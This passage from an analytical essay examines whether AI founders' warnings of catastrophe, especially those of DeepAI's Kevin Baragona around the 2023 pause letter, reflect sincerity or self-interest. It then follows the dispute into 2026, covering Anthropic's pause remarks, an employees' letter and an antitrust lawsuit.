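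Mitchell's remark about supporters raises the question of who funds the institute. According to PC Gamer, Elon Musk's foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor. Reuters first called the foundation the institute's primary funder, then corrected this to a major funder. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found the idea that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's own AI company, xAI, later competed with OpenAI, so the suspicion about him was reasonable, but it gives little reason to doubt the motives of the thousands of other signatories.

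Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2023. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he says that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run and adapt, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider reported that he was particularly worried about laws requiring a licence to develop AI.

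The cost of complying with such a law could by itself favour large companies. Suppose a licence cost $5 million a year to comply with. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it. Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst, told TechNewsWorld that strict rules could consolidate the market around established companies in this way.

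This shows that some companies could gain from fear, but not that their leaders invented it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May. But Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Wired in June that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Microsoft was one of the largest companies and had as much to gain from expensive licences as almost anyone, so it is odd that it didn't use fear of extinction if that fear was mainly a lobbying strategy for large companies.

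### The replies

The Future of Life Institute answered the accusation of hype directly. Its staff wrote that they knew of no natural barrier to AGI and expected it to arrive sooner than many people had predicted. They conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if they were right. As an example that didn't depend on AGI, they cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model designed to find medicines could instead propose new biochemical weapons.

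The institute said that it also cared about present harms and had supported measures against them, including the EU's AI Act. It noted that signatories might not agree with these answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

People can worry about both kinds of harm. The critics have a better point about attention, since newspapers have limited space and tend to fill it with the most frightening story. The Daily Mail's *The sprint to perfect AI is the 21st century's nuclear arms race*, the article built around Baragona's interview, put the fear that AI could "enslave humans" in its headline. It hardly mentions propaganda, the first danger raised in the letter. Baragona is a poor example of someone who ignores present harms, though, because he talked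 about faked images and lost jobs in several other interviews.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, doubted that the two kinds of danger were so separate. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen existential risks, because existing systems could influence decisions about nuclear war or climate change. If she is right, even a company that sells weaker AI would have to consider how people's use of its products could worsen those risks.

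### DeepAI's publicity in spring 2023

DeepAI's press page lists about thirty items dated from 30 March to 30 June 2023 and none from before the letter, although the company had been running for more than six years. DeepAI chose what to list and may have left out earlier coverage, but the letter clearly coincided with a great deal of attention. The Daily Mail called Baragona a "tech mogul" and one of the "leading experts" who had signed, which somewhat overstated the standing of a small company's founder.

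The press release on DeepAI's tenfold growth came out on 5 April, two weeks after the date on the letter and five days after the Daily Mail interview. It named an outside public relations contact. A cynic could easily see a campaign in which Baragona got into the news with a warning and then told journalists how popular his product was.

But the letter can't have caused much of that growth. Send2Press gives the tenfold figure for the past year, nearly all of which came before the letter. At a steady rate, DeepAI would have grown by only about 9% in the two weeks before the release. The company also gave no starting figure, and a tenfold rise from 10,000 users would be much less impressive than one from a million.

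The release doesn't mention danger, superintelligence or the pause. If Baragona was using fear to sell DeepAI, this was an obvious place to do it, but he promoted the site as free, fast and easy to use. That counts against the charge of hype, but it makes the charge of inconsistency look stronger. Within a week of comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons, Baragona told potential customers that his vision for the coming year was "to make AI accessible to users who don't even use computers".

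Baragona started appearing in the press in the spring of 2023, which fits sincere alarm as well as self-promotion. He dated his worries to about the spring of 2022, but few reporters would have wanted to hear them then. He told iTnews that before the surge in popularity AI was a "weird little thing in the corner no one outside tech cared about". ChatGPT changed that, and the letter gave reporters a list of people to call. Baragona may well have been both frightened and glad of the publicity.

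A private message or blog post from 2022 expressing the same fears, before there was any publicity to gain, would be better evidence. It would also help to know when DeepAI hired its publicist and whether the publicist offered Baragona to newspapers as a signatory. None of this is public.

### Who stood to gain from a pause

DeepAI would have had little to gain from the pause itself, which would have delayed the release of better models it could offer. Spinellis's theory about competitors catching up doesn't fit a company that had given up training large language models because of the cost. In principle, DeepAI could have gained a small and uncertain advantage if open-source developers had used the six months to close the gap with GPT-4, because it could have run their models cheaply.

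Ng's theory fits DeepAI even less well. The company hosted Stable Diffusion, an openly published model, so licences that discouraged open-source developers would have reduced its choice of models. Baragona also told iTnews that he didn't favour regulating AI specifically, which would be odd if he wanted to use regulation against his rivals.

His most plausible selfish motive is publicity. Signing cost him nothing, and since he accepted that a pause was unlikely to happen soon, he could be fairly confident that he would never have to live with its consequences. His signature would have been stronger evidence of sincerity if it had cost DeepAI money.

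Baragona reasoned the same way about other people. When the Daily Mail asked why Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hadn't signed, he said he could "only speculate" but thought it was because "they're signing the checks to expedite AI's progress". He pointed out that Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic. Cheryl Chumley, a columnist for The Washington Times (2023), quoted his remark and added, "Exactly. Follow the money."

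This explanation fits Pichai, who ran a company that was building and funding AI, better than it fits Gates, who had left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still had a financial interest in its success. Chumley also quoted Gates's own reason, which was that he didn't think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges", and many people with no money in AI would agree. About two months later, Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so his investments evidently didn't prevent him from endorsing a warning.

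By August 2026 Gates was making Baragona's argument too. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he says that people in the industry are very worried in private but keep quiet to protect "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". Ng had accused large companies of exaggerating the danger for money, and Gates now accused them of hiding it for the same reason. Both could be right about different companies at different times. But if money can explain a warning as easily as silence, a person's financial stake doesn't show whether the danger is real.

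A founder's warning about AI is evidence of danger only to the extent that the founder would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears a company founder say that it is. If the founder would say this 80% of the time when the danger was real and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should raise the estimate to about 18%. If the founder would say it 80% of the time either way, because it was good for business, the estimate should stay at 10%. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Finding out whether Baragona was right about superintelligence requires examining the argument itself.

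### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 frontier developers were talking about slowing down. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies digital policy, replied that a global pause was unworkable because every major government would have to join, each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could enforce the agreement against a powerful country. It also feared that Anthropic's warnings would encourage the American government to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China.

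The point about enforcement is serious. The group's opening argument, that "humans are still around" three years after the pause letter, is much weaker because the signatories' worst fears were about systems that nobody had yet built.

In July, Nolan (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Its signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they turned to the government because no company could safely slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that some critics dismissed such efforts as "motivated by profits or delusion". He also quoted a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest in fast progress as well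 as in favourable rules.

Then in September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down together. They say slower progress cheats customers by giving them less for their subscriptions than competition would have. The plaintiffs also think AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The court can decide whether there was an illegal agreement without deciding how dangerous AI is.

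The charge of self-interest is stronger against these companies than against DeepAI. When Anthropic warns that frontier models are becoming dangerous, it is also telling customers how capable its own product is. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from one another and from newcomers, but they would have to hold back models they had spent billions of dollars developing.

DeepAI has no such models to hold back and cannot make the others slow down. As a paying customer of other companies, it is in much the same position as the subscribers who sued. It now sells some of the models people worry about, so a frightening news story about Claude or GPT-6 might bring it a few customers. But Baragona is not known to have publicly warned of catastrophe since DeepAI began selling them.
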